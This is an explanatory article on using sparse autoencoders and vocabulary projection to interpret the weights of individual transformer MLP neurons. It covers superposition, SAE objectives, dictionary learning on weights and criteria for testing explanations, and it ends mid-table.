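# Explaining the Weights of Individual Neurons with Sparse Autoencoders

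## Neurons, weights, activations and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a vector (a list of numbers) as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Since 2023 researchers have used it mostly to study the internals of language models. They run text through a model, collect the intermediate vectors it computes, and train the autoencoder to rebuild them. When this goes well, many dictionary entries stand for something a person can recognise, such as an apostrophe or the word "the".

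The collected vectors exist only while the model is processing text, but the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, persist between texts. A smaller and newer body of work applies the same dictionaries to the weights, usually one neuron at a time, to find out what a neuron is built to do, not just what it did on some sample of text.

### What one neuron computes

The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token position. Each layer reads this vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the vector is 768 numbers long. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every possible next token.

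A transformer's attention layers move information between positions. Its feed-forward layers, also called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, process each position separately. The feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020).

A parameter, or weight, is a number that training fixes and that stays the same for every input. An activation is a number or vector that the network computes on one particular input. A single MLP neuron contains both. In the older, plain design it has a read vector w_in and a write vector w_out, each as long as the residual stream. Leaving out constant bias terms, the whole layer computes

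MLP(x) = Σ_i f(w_in,i · x) w_out,i

where x is the residual stream (most models first rescale it, a step called layer normalisation) and i runs over the neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of its read vector with x. It passes the result through a simple function f, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its write vector, multiplied by that activation, to the residual stream. Everything in the formula is a parameter except x and what follows from x. Geva and colleagues call the read vectors "keys" and the write vectors "values", and both names still turn up in the literature.

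Most current models use a gated design, which comes from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. Here a neuron has a third weight vector, the gate vector w_gate, and its activation is a product:

a(x) = σ(w_gate · x) (w_in · x)

The function σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU, usually Swish (x times the logistic function of x) or GELU. To compare gated layers fairly with the plain design, Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048, so that the three matrices had as many parameters as the original two. The gated versions still predicted missing text slightly better. Log-perplexity, where lower is better, fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with a Swish gate. Shazeer offers no explanation for the improvement and attributes it to "divine benevolence". The Swish version is now standard in open models including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according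 to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). In model code, the matrices that hold the gate, read and write vectors are usually called gate-proj, up-proj and down-proj respectively.

A made-up neuron with a residual stream of only three numbers shows the arithmetic. Let

- w_gate = (1, 0, −1)
- w_in = (0.5, 1, 0)
- w_out = (0, 0.2, −0.1)

and let the input be x = (2, 1, −1). The gate dot product is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, and Swish turns 3 into about 2.86. The read dot product is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The activation is 2.86 × 2, or about 5.72, so the neuron adds 5.72 × (0, 0.2, −0.1) = (0, 1.14, −0.57) to the residual stream, which becomes (2, 2.14, −1.57). The table gives the same neuron on two more inputs.

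| Input x | w_gate · x | w_in · x | Activation | Added to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −1) | 3 | 2 | 5.72 | (0, 1.14, −0.57) |
| (2, −3, −1) | 3 | −2 | −5.72 | (0, −1.14, 0.57) |
| (−2, 3, 1) | −3 | 2 | −0.28 | (0, −0.06, 0.03) |

The nine weights are the same in every row. When the gate is open, the sign of the read dot product determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its write vector. The neuron has almost no effect when the gate is shut, but the effect isn't exactly zero because Swish still returns a small negative number.

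Neurons in real language models have both positive and negative activations. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 18 of Google's Gemma-2-2B whose activation reaches +2.76 on computer code full of comparison and minus signs, and −4.53 on a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817". An explanation of only its positive activations would leave out its response to text like the second example.

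In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out another consequence of the product form. Flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out doesn't change the neuron's behavior, because the two minus signs cancel. So whether a gated neuron's write vector points towards a concept or away from it can only be interpreted together with the read vector.

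### Reading a weight vector in words

A write vector is a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, which nobody can read directly. The usual method for interpreting it is vocabulary projection. The model computes token scores by multiplying its final residual stream by the unembedding matrix. That step is linear, so the same multiplication works on a single write vector and gives one score per token. The vector promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest.

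Suppose the made-up neuron is in a model with three tokens, whose columns in the unembedding matrix are (0, 2, 0) for "tea", (0, 0, −3) for "horse" and (1, 0, 0) for "the". The dot product of the write vector (0, 0.2, −0.1) with each column is then 0.4 for "tea", 0.3 for "horse" and 0 for "the". On the table's first input the activation is 5.72, so the neuron raises the score of "tea" by 2.29 and that of "horse" by 1.71. The model turns scores into probabilities by taking their exponentials and rescaling the results to sum to one. Before rescaling, the neuron multiplies the value for "tea" by about ten and the value for "horse" by between five and six. On the second input it divides them by the same factors.

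*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu et al., 2022) splits the effect this way. In its terms, the 0.4 is a "static score", which depends only on the parameters, and the 5.72 is a "dynamic coefficient", which depends on the input. Because the same coefficient multiplies every token's static score, the neuron's ranking of tokens is fixed, except that a negative activation reverses it.

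In GPT-2, the top tokens of one write vector include *drinks*, *coffee*, *tea*, *soda*, *burgers* and *sushi*, and those of another include *which*, *whose*, *whom* and *wherein*. To test how typical this is, graduate students looked for patterns in the top thirty tokens of 280 write vectors from two models. They could assign 37% of the tokens to some concept in GPT-2, and 55% in a model trained on Wikipedia text. For random vectors, the figures were 16% and 23%. The gap is real, but the random baseline shows that people also find themes in lists of words that have none.

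Projection also assumes that a middle layer encodes its output in the same way as the vectors the output layer reads. The 2020 study tested this on the Wikipedia model, which has sixteen layers. For each neuron, the researchers found the text that most strongly activated its read vector and checked whether the next word in that text was the top token of the write vector. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with a chance rate of 0.0004%. The evidence for projection is therefore much stronger in later layers, and a meaningless word list from an early layer may be due to the method rather than the neuron.

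Read and gate vectors can be projected through the same matrix. Gerstner and Schütze projected all three vectors of selected neurons in OLMo-7B, an open model. One neuron in layer 28 responds when the residual stream already leans towards "review", and adds more of "review" to it. It fires most strongly at places like the line break after an e-book's description, where a review often starts.

### Why one neuron carries several concepts

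The "review" neuron was chosen because it is unusually clean. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to, or promote, several unrelated concepts. The standard example comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which studied a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. One of those neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

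Annotators in the 2020 key-value study read the 25 text snippets that most activated each of 160 read vectors and found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. This figure probably overstates how much neurons mix unrelated patterns, because a recurring last word and a recurring topic could each count as a pattern, and some neurons combine the two sensibly. For example, one fires on military text that ends in "base" or "bases".

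The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produces this effect in a toy network that compresses the strengths of five concepts into two numbers (h = Wx) and is trained to recover all five (y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)). If the concepts are usually present together, the network stores the two most important in perpendicular directions and drops the rest. When each concept is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

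This arrangement causes interference between concepts. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if one concept is present at strength 1, taking dot products also gives readings of 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative bias can remove the small positive ones. This works as long as few concepts are present at once, because the errors from each concept add up.

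The gain is modest in two dimensions but enormous in many, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, while the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same toy network but treats all concepts as equally important, reports that the concepts' vectors can stay perpendicular while the network represents no more concepts than it has dimensions. Beyond that, they have to overlap.

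If concept directions overlap, a read vector that points exactly at one concept still has small non-zero dot products with many others. Some of what looks like a mixture of concepts in a neuron's weights may therefore only reflect this overlap.

Elhage and colleagues wrote of their toy model that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Superposition is also not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample in which four equally common concepts, A, B, C and D, never occur together and each determines the next token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts correctly after A and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic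 neuron has the lower loss, so training favors it even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues had tried to build language models without superposition, and they concluded from this example that doing so would not make each neuron represent a single concept.

### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions and only a few are present at a time, it should be possible to recover them from enough examples. This is what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, it has an encoder and a decoder:

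z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The input x is an activation vector from the model under study. The encoder turns it into a much longer vector z, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. The decoder adds up the dictionary's vectors, weighted by z, to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. Each feature has two directions: a row of W_enc that detects it and a column of W_dec that rebuilds it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) forced the two directions to be the same. Most later SAEs let them differ, so comparing a neuron's weights with a feature requires choosing which direction to use.

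A feature on its own looks a good deal like a plain MLP neuron. It takes a dot product, applies ReLU, and adds a fixed vector in proportion. What makes it different is the training objective:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the entries of z, and it pushes most of them to zero. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct its input well from a dense mixture that nobody can interpret. A larger λ gives sparser codes but worse reconstruction, and a smaller λ does the reverse (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*).

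The L1 penalty makes active features look weaker than they are. Suppose a single feature with a direction of length 1 accounts for the whole input, and its true strength is 3. The autoencoder minimises (3 − z)² + λz, and the minimum is at z = 3 − λ/2 rather than at 3. Gao and colleagues avoided this with a TopK rule, in which the encoder keeps the k largest entries of z, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) later applied the limit across a whole batch of inputs, so that a complicated token can use more features than a simple one.

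Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons they studied. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream. One of the clearer results is a feature that Cunningham and colleagues found in a small model. It fires almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the score of "s" as the next token, as expected from words like "let's".

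SAEs still reconstruct activations imperfectly. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream with their largest autoencoder's output, the model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Good reconstruction also does not guarantee meaningful features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every vector from a single entry without revealing any structure.

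The part of the model that the training vectors come from also matters. The SAE of Bricken and colleagues is trained on vectors of 512 neuron activations, so each of its directions has one component per neuron. An SAE trained on the residual stream has directions with the same number of dimensions as a neuron's read, gate and write vectors, so a feature can be compared with a weight vector by taking their dot product. Using SAEs on individual neurons' weights depends on this match because the dictionaries are still learned from activations, and a model can produce far more activations than it has weight vectors.

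### Two questions about the same neuron

One way to explain a neuron is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, and look for what they share. Another is to work out from the neuron's weights what it does on any input, which in principle requires no text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) applies the second approach to SAE features. It criticizes the usual pipeline for inferring meaning from activation patterns and assuming that every feature has a meaning to find.

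The answers can differ. For example, the made-up neuron could have a fourth input coordinate with a weight of zero in both its read and gate vectors. If this coordinate happens to be large in the sample of text whenever the first one is, it will be large in all the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. An observer would reasonably include it in the explanation, even though it has no effect on the neuron's activation.

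Weights can also be misleading. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose write vector points away from "again". Its gate and read vectors point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.72), so their dot products with the input x tend to have opposite signs, and the activation should usually be negative. In actual text, however, the activation is often positive, typically on punctuation before words such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The neuron's equation holds for every x, but it contains no information about which values of x the rest of the model produces.

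The equation also lacks an interpretation of each direction, and without one, a dot product of 2 with a direction explains nothing. Vocabulary projection names directions using the model's own tokens, and an SAE names them using features learned on activations. An explanation of weights that uses SAE features therefore still depends indirectly on data, and it needs separate tests, such as whether deleting a part of the weight vector removes the matching part of the behaviour.

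A neuron's weight vector is fixed, but it may hold several concepts at once. These are easy to miss in write vectors, because the top tokens in a vocabulary projection often share one theme. The annotators of the 2022 study counted only 1.1 concepts per write vector in GPT-2 and 1.5 in the Wikipedia model, but they saw just thirty tokens out of tens or hundreds of thousands, so they would have missed any concept further down the ranking. Avrahamy and colleagues searched the whole vocabulary when they decomposed the write vector of another layer-18 neuron in Gemma-2-2B. They found parts that suppress words about riding, promote words for parents and suppress words about machinery.

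On the read side, such a mixture can separate, since one text may activate the neuron through one concept and another text through a different one. But whatever activates the neuron, it adds the same write vector to the residual stream, which combines riding, parents and machinery. The input changes only the vector's size and sign.

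## Why sparse autoencoders are trained on activations and not on weights

A sparse autoencoder can be trained on any large collection of vectors of equal length, which could be the weight vectors of a model's neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces SAEs to work on sparse coding that goes back to the 1990s, long before transformers. The case for using activations depends on how sparse the vectors are likely to be, how many of them exist, and how anyone could check the result.

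### Few concepts per input, many inputs per neuron

*Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (2024), which applies SAEs to models of microscopy images, spells out the assumptions behind the usual practice. An activation vector is a sum of concept directions d_m with strengths z_m:

x = Σ_m z_m d_m

On any one input, almost all the strengths are zero. This is plausible for language models because any given sentence, such as one about tax law, is unrelated to most of the topics a model can represent.

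Putting this x into a neuron's read vector gives

w_in · x = Σ_m z_m (w_in · d_m)

Only a few terms of the sum matter on a single input. But the read vector is the same for every input, and each concept appears somewhere in a large body of text, so adjusting w_in · d_m for any of them can reduce the training loss. The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean has one read vector for all four, although hardly any text contains all four.

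Sparse activations even allow a neuron's weights to combine many directions. If concepts almost never occur together, a neuron can respond to two or even twenty of them with little interference. Ordinary training has no term that penalises a neuron for combining twenty directions instead of two.

This doesn't prove that weights are dense. Many neurons may combine only a few directions, but that has to be measured, whereas for activations there is a reason to expect sparsity in advance. "Sparse" can also mean either that a few dictionary entries are enough to rebuild a weight vector, or that the vector has non-zero dot products with only a few concept directions. A read vector that equals one concept direction is sparse in the first sense, but it still has non-zero dot products with every direction that overlaps with that one, so other concepts can also affect the neuron.

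### A dictionary that copies the neurons

Activations are also practically unlimited, because running the model on more text produces more of them. *Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable directions*, an early report on the method, used 10 to 50 million activation vectors per autoencoder. Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-feature autoencoder on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, about 2,500 tokens per feature.

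A layer of Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons, each with one read vector, and running the model on more text doesn't add any. With so few vectors, an SAE can reconstruct them all perfectly without learning anything useful.

Take n weight vectors w_1, …, w_n that all point in different directions. Give the dictionary n entries, where entry j is the j-th weight vector scaled to length 1:

d_j = w_j / ‖w_j‖

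Use the same vectors as the rows of the encoder, leave out the biases, and let the TopK rule keep one entry (k = 1). When the input is w_i, the encoder computes

d_j · w_i = ‖w_i‖ cos θ_ij

for each j, where θ_ij is the angle between the two weight vectors. The cosine is 1 when j = i and smaller otherwise. So the encoder keeps entry i at strength ‖w_i‖, and the decoder returns ‖w_i‖ d_i, which is w_i. The error is zero for every neuron, with one active entry each.

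For example, suppose three neurons have the read vectors (3, 4), (4, 3) and (0, 2), and the dictionary entries are (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). For the first neuron, the encoder computes 5, 4.8 and 4. It keeps only the 5, which recovers the neuron's read vector, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

An L1 penalty doesn't rule this out. By the triangle inequality, a combination of length-1 entries with total strength ‖z‖₁ has length at most ‖z‖₁. Any dictionary that rebuilds w_i exactly therefore has a penalty of at least λ‖w_i‖. The copied dictionary has exactly that penalty, and no other dictionary has a lower loss.

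A dictionary that only copies the neurons doesn't explain them. If feature 4,117 is a copy of neuron 4,117, and the neuron mixes four concepts, the feature mixes the same four. A dictionary of a common size, 16,384 entries, could hold a copy of every neuron in the Gemma layer and still have 7,168 entries left.

Gradient descent might not reach a solution that copies the neurons exactly, but better training would bring it closer. *Sparse MLP Distillation* provides a partial real example. It trained an MLP with four times as many neurons to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, with an L1 penalty on its activations. Of the new neurons, 29% had write vectors that almost matched those of an original neuron. That network learned from plentiful activations, so its training favored copying less than training an SAE on 9,216 examples would. Some of the copies may also be legitimate, if the original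 neurons were already good units.

A single layer leaves little room to fix this by shrinking the dictionary so that several neurons have to share each entry. To separate more concepts than the residual stream has dimensions, the dictionary needs more entries than dimensions, but it also needs far fewer entries than the layer has neurons to force sharing. These limits are only a factor of four apart in both Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions and 9,216 neurons per layer, and the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 and 3,072.

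Pooling all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B would give 239,616 read vectors, a much better training set if different layers use many of the same directions. Another way to get more weights is to train more networks. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* retrained seven weight matrices of an existing model 60,000 times to produce training data for a transformer that reads other networks' weights. Doing this at the scale of a modern language model would take too much compute.

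### Word embeddings, where the argument doesn't apply

Neither objection applies to a language model's embedding table. The table has one row of learned weights for each token, and that row is the vector that enters the residual stream when the token appears. Each row is therefore also, in effect, an activation. A row represents a single token, which has only a few meanings, and a table has tens of thousands of rows.

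Researchers applied sparse coding to tables of this kind before they applied it to transformers. The tables came from word2vec and GloVe, older methods that produce one vector per word and no further network. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, started from a prediction about ambiguous words. Under their model of how text arises, the vector of a word with two senses is approximately a weighted average of the vectors the senses would have had as separate words:

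v ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) v₁ + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) v₂

where f₁ and f₂ count how often each sense occurs. If three-quarters of the uses of "tie" meant clothing and one-quarter meant a drawn match, its vector would be 0.75 of the first and 0.25 of the second.

They tested this by merging random pairs of words into artificial words, retraining, and comparing the new vectors with the predicted ones. With ten merged pairs, the cosine similarity was about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7.

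The senses can't be recovered from the average alone, since infinitely many pairs of vectors have the same average. Arora and colleagues recovered them by requiring all words to share one dictionary. They used 300-dimensional vectors trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, about 2,000 dictionary entries, and at most five entries per word. They used far fewer entries than words so that a typical entry would have to help express several words, which prevents the copying solution.

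For "tie", the algorithm chose five entries, whose nearest words include *trousers* and *blouse*, *season* and *teams*, *scoreline* and *goalless*, *wires* and *cables*, and *operatic* and *soprano*. The last entry is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues note that the last one or two often are. They also discarded about 100 entries that seemed meaningless. To test the algorithm on 200 ambiguous words, they mixed each word's true senses with senses of other words to make a set of twenty candidates. When the algorithm picked four candidates per word, 65% of its picks were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, roughly the level of non-native English speakers.

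In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,000 units on the vectors of 15,000 words. To test whether a unit had a recognisable theme, they showed people the four words that activated it most strongly, plus one that didn't belong, and asked them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 23% of the time for the original GloVe dimensions and 68% for the autoencoder's units, compared with 20% for guessing. With word2vec the figures were 26% and 75%. The word "remote" activated separate units for mountain villages and for the buttons of a remote control.

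Subramanian and colleagues also mention the copying solution, in which there are as many units as words, so each word can have its own unit. They call the result highly interpretable but much worse for other tasks. The units are interpretable when they copy words because a word like "teapot" is already a readable name, whereas a unit that copied a neuron would only have a label like "neuron 4,117".

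The table compares these data sets with the data a model's neurons could supply. The vocabulary size for the work on word senses follows from the merging experiment. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Training vectors | Number of vectors | Dictionary entries | Vectors per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 activations | 40 billion | 16 million | 2,500 |
| Word vectors, Arora and colleagues | about 67,000 | about 2,000 | 33 |
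| Word vectors, Subramanian and colleagues | 15,000 | 1,000 | 15 |
| Read vectors, all layers of Gemma-2-2B | 239,616 | 16,384 | 15 |
| Read vectors, one layer of Gemma-2-2B | 9,216 | 16,384 | 0.6 |

Judged only by the number of samples, an SAE trained on the read vectors from all of a model's layers seems no less likely to work than SPINE was. Having too few samples is a decisive objection to training on one layer, but a fairly weak one to training on all of them together. However, we also need a reason to expect sparsity, and we don't have one for the pooled neurons. Write vectors come closest to providing one, because the network adds them to the residual stream, as it does embedding rows. But it adds each embedding row by itself, whereas it adds a neuron's write vector in a sum with those of thousands of other neurons.

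### Dictionaries learned from weights

No published work appears to have trained a sparse autoencoder on the weight vectors of a transformer's neurons. The nearest thing comes from model compression. Makhov, Shopkhoev and colleagues (2025), in *CoSpaDi*, learn sparse dictionaries of Llama and Qwen weight matrices in order to store the models in less space. They approximate each matrix as

W ≈ DS

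where D holds k dictionary entries and each column of S has at most s non-zero numbers. The fitting alternates between two steps. With D fixed, a greedy search picks the entries for each column of W. With S fixed, the entries are updated one after another.

In the matrices that hold read and gate vectors, each column of W is one neuron's vector, so this is literally dictionary learning on neuron weights. In the third MLP matrix, each column holds the weights from all the neurons in the layer to a single coordinate of the residual stream, rather than one neuron's write vector.

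Makhov and colleagues tried values of k/s from 1 to 5 on Llama-3.2-1B and got the best results at 2, which lets each column use half the dictionary. By their storage formula, a 20% reduction in size then allows roughly 1,090 entries out of 2,180 for a read vector of 2,048 numbers, which is too many terms for anyone to read as an explanation. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), which works on activations, uses an average of 32 active entries out of at least 24,576.

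Neurons may still have a shorter description. Makhov and colleagues chose the ratio for accuracy at a fixed storage size, and they did not try anything close to the sparsity of an SAE. They tested accuracy, prediction and speed, but not whether the entries mean anything to a person.

One of their results bears on pooling. When several layers of Llama-2-7B shared a dictionary, average benchmark accuracy at 20% compression was 59.3%, compared with 57.3% when each layer had its own. Sharing saves storage that can be used to fit the weights more closely, so the gain is not direct evidence that the layers share concepts. But if the layers had nothing in common, sharing should have lowered accuracy.

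Fine-tuning offers another supply of weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's matrices and trains a small addition BA to each. At rank 1, the addition consists of one read vector and one write vector. Public repositories hold hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, according to *Adapters as Data* (2026), which trains an autoencoder on their weights. This solves the shortage of examples, but the autoencoder learns a space for generating and editing adapters rather than a sparse dictionary of what they do.

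*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses SAEs, but it describes an adapter by what the adapter adds to the residual stream on an input x, which is a multiple of BAx and therefore an activation. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), the fine-tuning update is a sparse dictionary. Each entry has one direction that triggers it and another that it adds, and a TopK rule selects which entries to apply. The entries are trained to improve performance on the new task, so they describe what fine-tuning added and not the original weights. *Share Your Attention* (2025) builds the attention matrices of different layers from shared matrices, which are also learned from the network's training loss.

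### Checking the reconstruction

Researchers can test an activation SAE by splicing its reconstructions into a forward pass and measuring how much worse the model predicts text, as Gao and colleagues did with GPT-4. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) reports that reconstructions still increase loss significantly, even after recent improvements to SAEs. Fine-tuning the model around an already trained SAE removed 30% to 55% of that increase, so part of it comes from a mismatch that the model can adapt to.

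The same test is possible for weights: replace w with its reconstruction ŵ and run the model. It measures something different from the error that an SAE trained on weights would minimise. On an input x, a neuron's dot product changes by (w − ŵ) · x. Averaged over inputs, the square of this change is

(w − ŵ)ᵀ G (w − ŵ), where G = E[x xᵀ]

The matrix G records which directions the activations take and how large they are in each direction. Suppose the first coordinate of x is typically about 10 in size and the second about 1. An error of 0.1 in the first weight then shifts the dot product by about 1, while the same error in the second weight shifts it by about 0.1. The ordinary squared error, ‖w − ŵ‖², is the same for both errors.

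Makhov and colleagues measured how much this matters. They compressed Llama-3.2-1B by 20% with their dictionary and with a standard low-rank approximation, in which all columns share one smaller set of directions. They fitted each method once to the weights alone and once with errors weighted by activations from 256 passages of text. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens over which the model spreads its prediction, so lower is better.

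| Llama-3.2-1B | Average accuracy (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 11.6 |
| Low-rank, weights only | 23.9 | 2,900,000 |
| Dictionary, weights only | 24.5 | 330,000 |
| Low-rank, activation-weighted | 37.6 | 170 |
| Dictionary, activation-weighted | 42.7 | 64 |

Guessing would score about 25% on these benchmarks. The dictionary fitted to the weights alone broke the model, while the one that took account of activations damaged it badly but left it working. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang et al., 2026) reports the same conflict in a milder form when one GPT-2 matrix is split into two sparse ones. At 75% sparsity, the version fitted to activations had a higher relative error in the weights than the version fitted without data (0.415 against 0.366), but the model predicted text better with it.

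A dictionary of weights therefore needs activations, at least to decide which errors matter. A dictionary fitted to weights alone may still be useful because it keeps directions that the sampled text rarely activates. Yan and colleagues extracted useful circuits (small sets of units that carry out a task) from theirs.

A splicing test also can't detect the copied dictionary, which would pass with no loss because it rebuilds each neuron exactly. Detecting it requires neurons that weren't used to train the dictionary. Fresh text supplies as many unseen activation vectors as needed, but testing a dictionary of weights means holding back some of a few thousand neurons and checking whether entries learned from the rest can rebuild them sparsely.

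### What activation features leave out

There are strong practical reasons to train SAEs on activations, but the training objective depends only on the activations at one place in the model. If every layer after that place were replaced with random weights, those activations would not change, so an SAE trained on them would be the same, even though the model would now use the features in a completely different way or not at all.

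Cao and colleagues criticize existing methods because finding a feature does not directly reveal which weights create, use or transform it. For example, a feature that fires on apostrophes shows that the residual stream carries information about apostrophes at that point, but not which neurons wrote that information or which ones read it later.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, goes further and argues that SAEs are likely to find features of the activations instead of features of the model. In one of its examples, activations lie along a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 features could fit the curve well by assigning one feature to each short segment. But the model might represent the curve as a combination of a few directions and use only those. The SAE would then score well on reconstruction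 error and sparsity, even though its 500 features would be the wrong units for describing what the next layer does.

The post's title includes the word "may", and the example doesn't show that this happens often. A researcher could find out whether it does by checking which directions the later layers respond to, but that requires studying the weights or intervening on the running model, which the SAE doesn't do.

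Describing the network neuron by neuron does not avoid the problem. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that such a description is perfectly accurate, but far too long and built from polysemantic parts. They therefore split the whole network's parameters into new components. Their objections to activation dictionaries include large reconstruction errors and the lack of a unique set of features.

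Solid evidence supports the second objection. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations of a feed-forward layer in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. With about 131,000 features, only 30% appeared in both dictionaries. They suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as the list of features the model "truly" uses. Arora and colleagues had found substantial overlap when they repeated their sparse coding with a dictionary about sixty-five times smaller.

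More training data helps only up to a point, which depends on what the SAE is for. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied the number of training activations and found that SAEs can reconstruct activations well with substantially fewer than usual. Independent runs needed more data to learn the same features, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that a dictionary's features would reappear in another run.

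The choice of text matters as well as the quantity. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) tries to avoid relying on outside data sets by training on text that the model generates. This excludes text unlike anything the model would produce, but a concept that rarely appears in the model's unprompted output will also be rare in the training data.

An SAE trained on activations can lack features needed to explain a neuron's weights. Suppose the SAE's training text contained no Korean. The SAE would have no examples to learn a Korean feature from, but a neuron that responds to Korean would still have the same weights. A researcher who wrote that neuron's read vector in terms of the SAE's features would have no feature for the Korean part. That part would end up in the reconstruction error, or spread in small amounts over unrelated features.

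## What an explanation of a neuron's weights has to show

A dictionary with no Korean feature still produces a list of features for a neuron that responds to Korean, and the list may look sensible. Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims in interpretability research. A list of features is falsifiable only if the researcher has decided what would count against it. Seven tests are useful, although an explanation can pass any one of them and still be wrong. They are reconstruction, prediction, coverage of all the neuron's weight vectors, causation, controls, stability and brevity.

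### Reconstruction

Adding up the parts of an explanation should give back something close to the original weight vector. Call the original w, the sum ŵ, and the difference e = w − ŵ. As the compression experiments on Llama showed, the length of e is a poor guide to the damage it does. What matters is how far it shifts the neuron's dot product on inputs that occur. On one input x the shift is e · x, and its square is

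(e · x)² = (eᵀx)(xᵀe) = eᵀ(xxᵀ)e

Since e is the same for every input, averaging eᵀxxᵀe over inputs gives the weighted error eᵀGe, where G = E[xxᵀ]. The plain squared error ranks reconstructions the same way only if G is a multiple of the identity matrix, which would mean that activations are equally large on average in every direction.

Suppose a neuron has the read vector (0.1, 2), and the residual stream is (30, 1) on half of all inputs and (30, −1) on the other half. Then G has 900 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

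| Read vector | Length of error | Cosine with original | Dot product with (30, 1) | Dot product with (30, −1) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.1, 2) | – | – | 5 | 1 | – |
| Version A (0, 2) | 0.1 | 0.999 | 2 | −2 | 9 |
| Version B (0.1, 1) | 1 | 0.999 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

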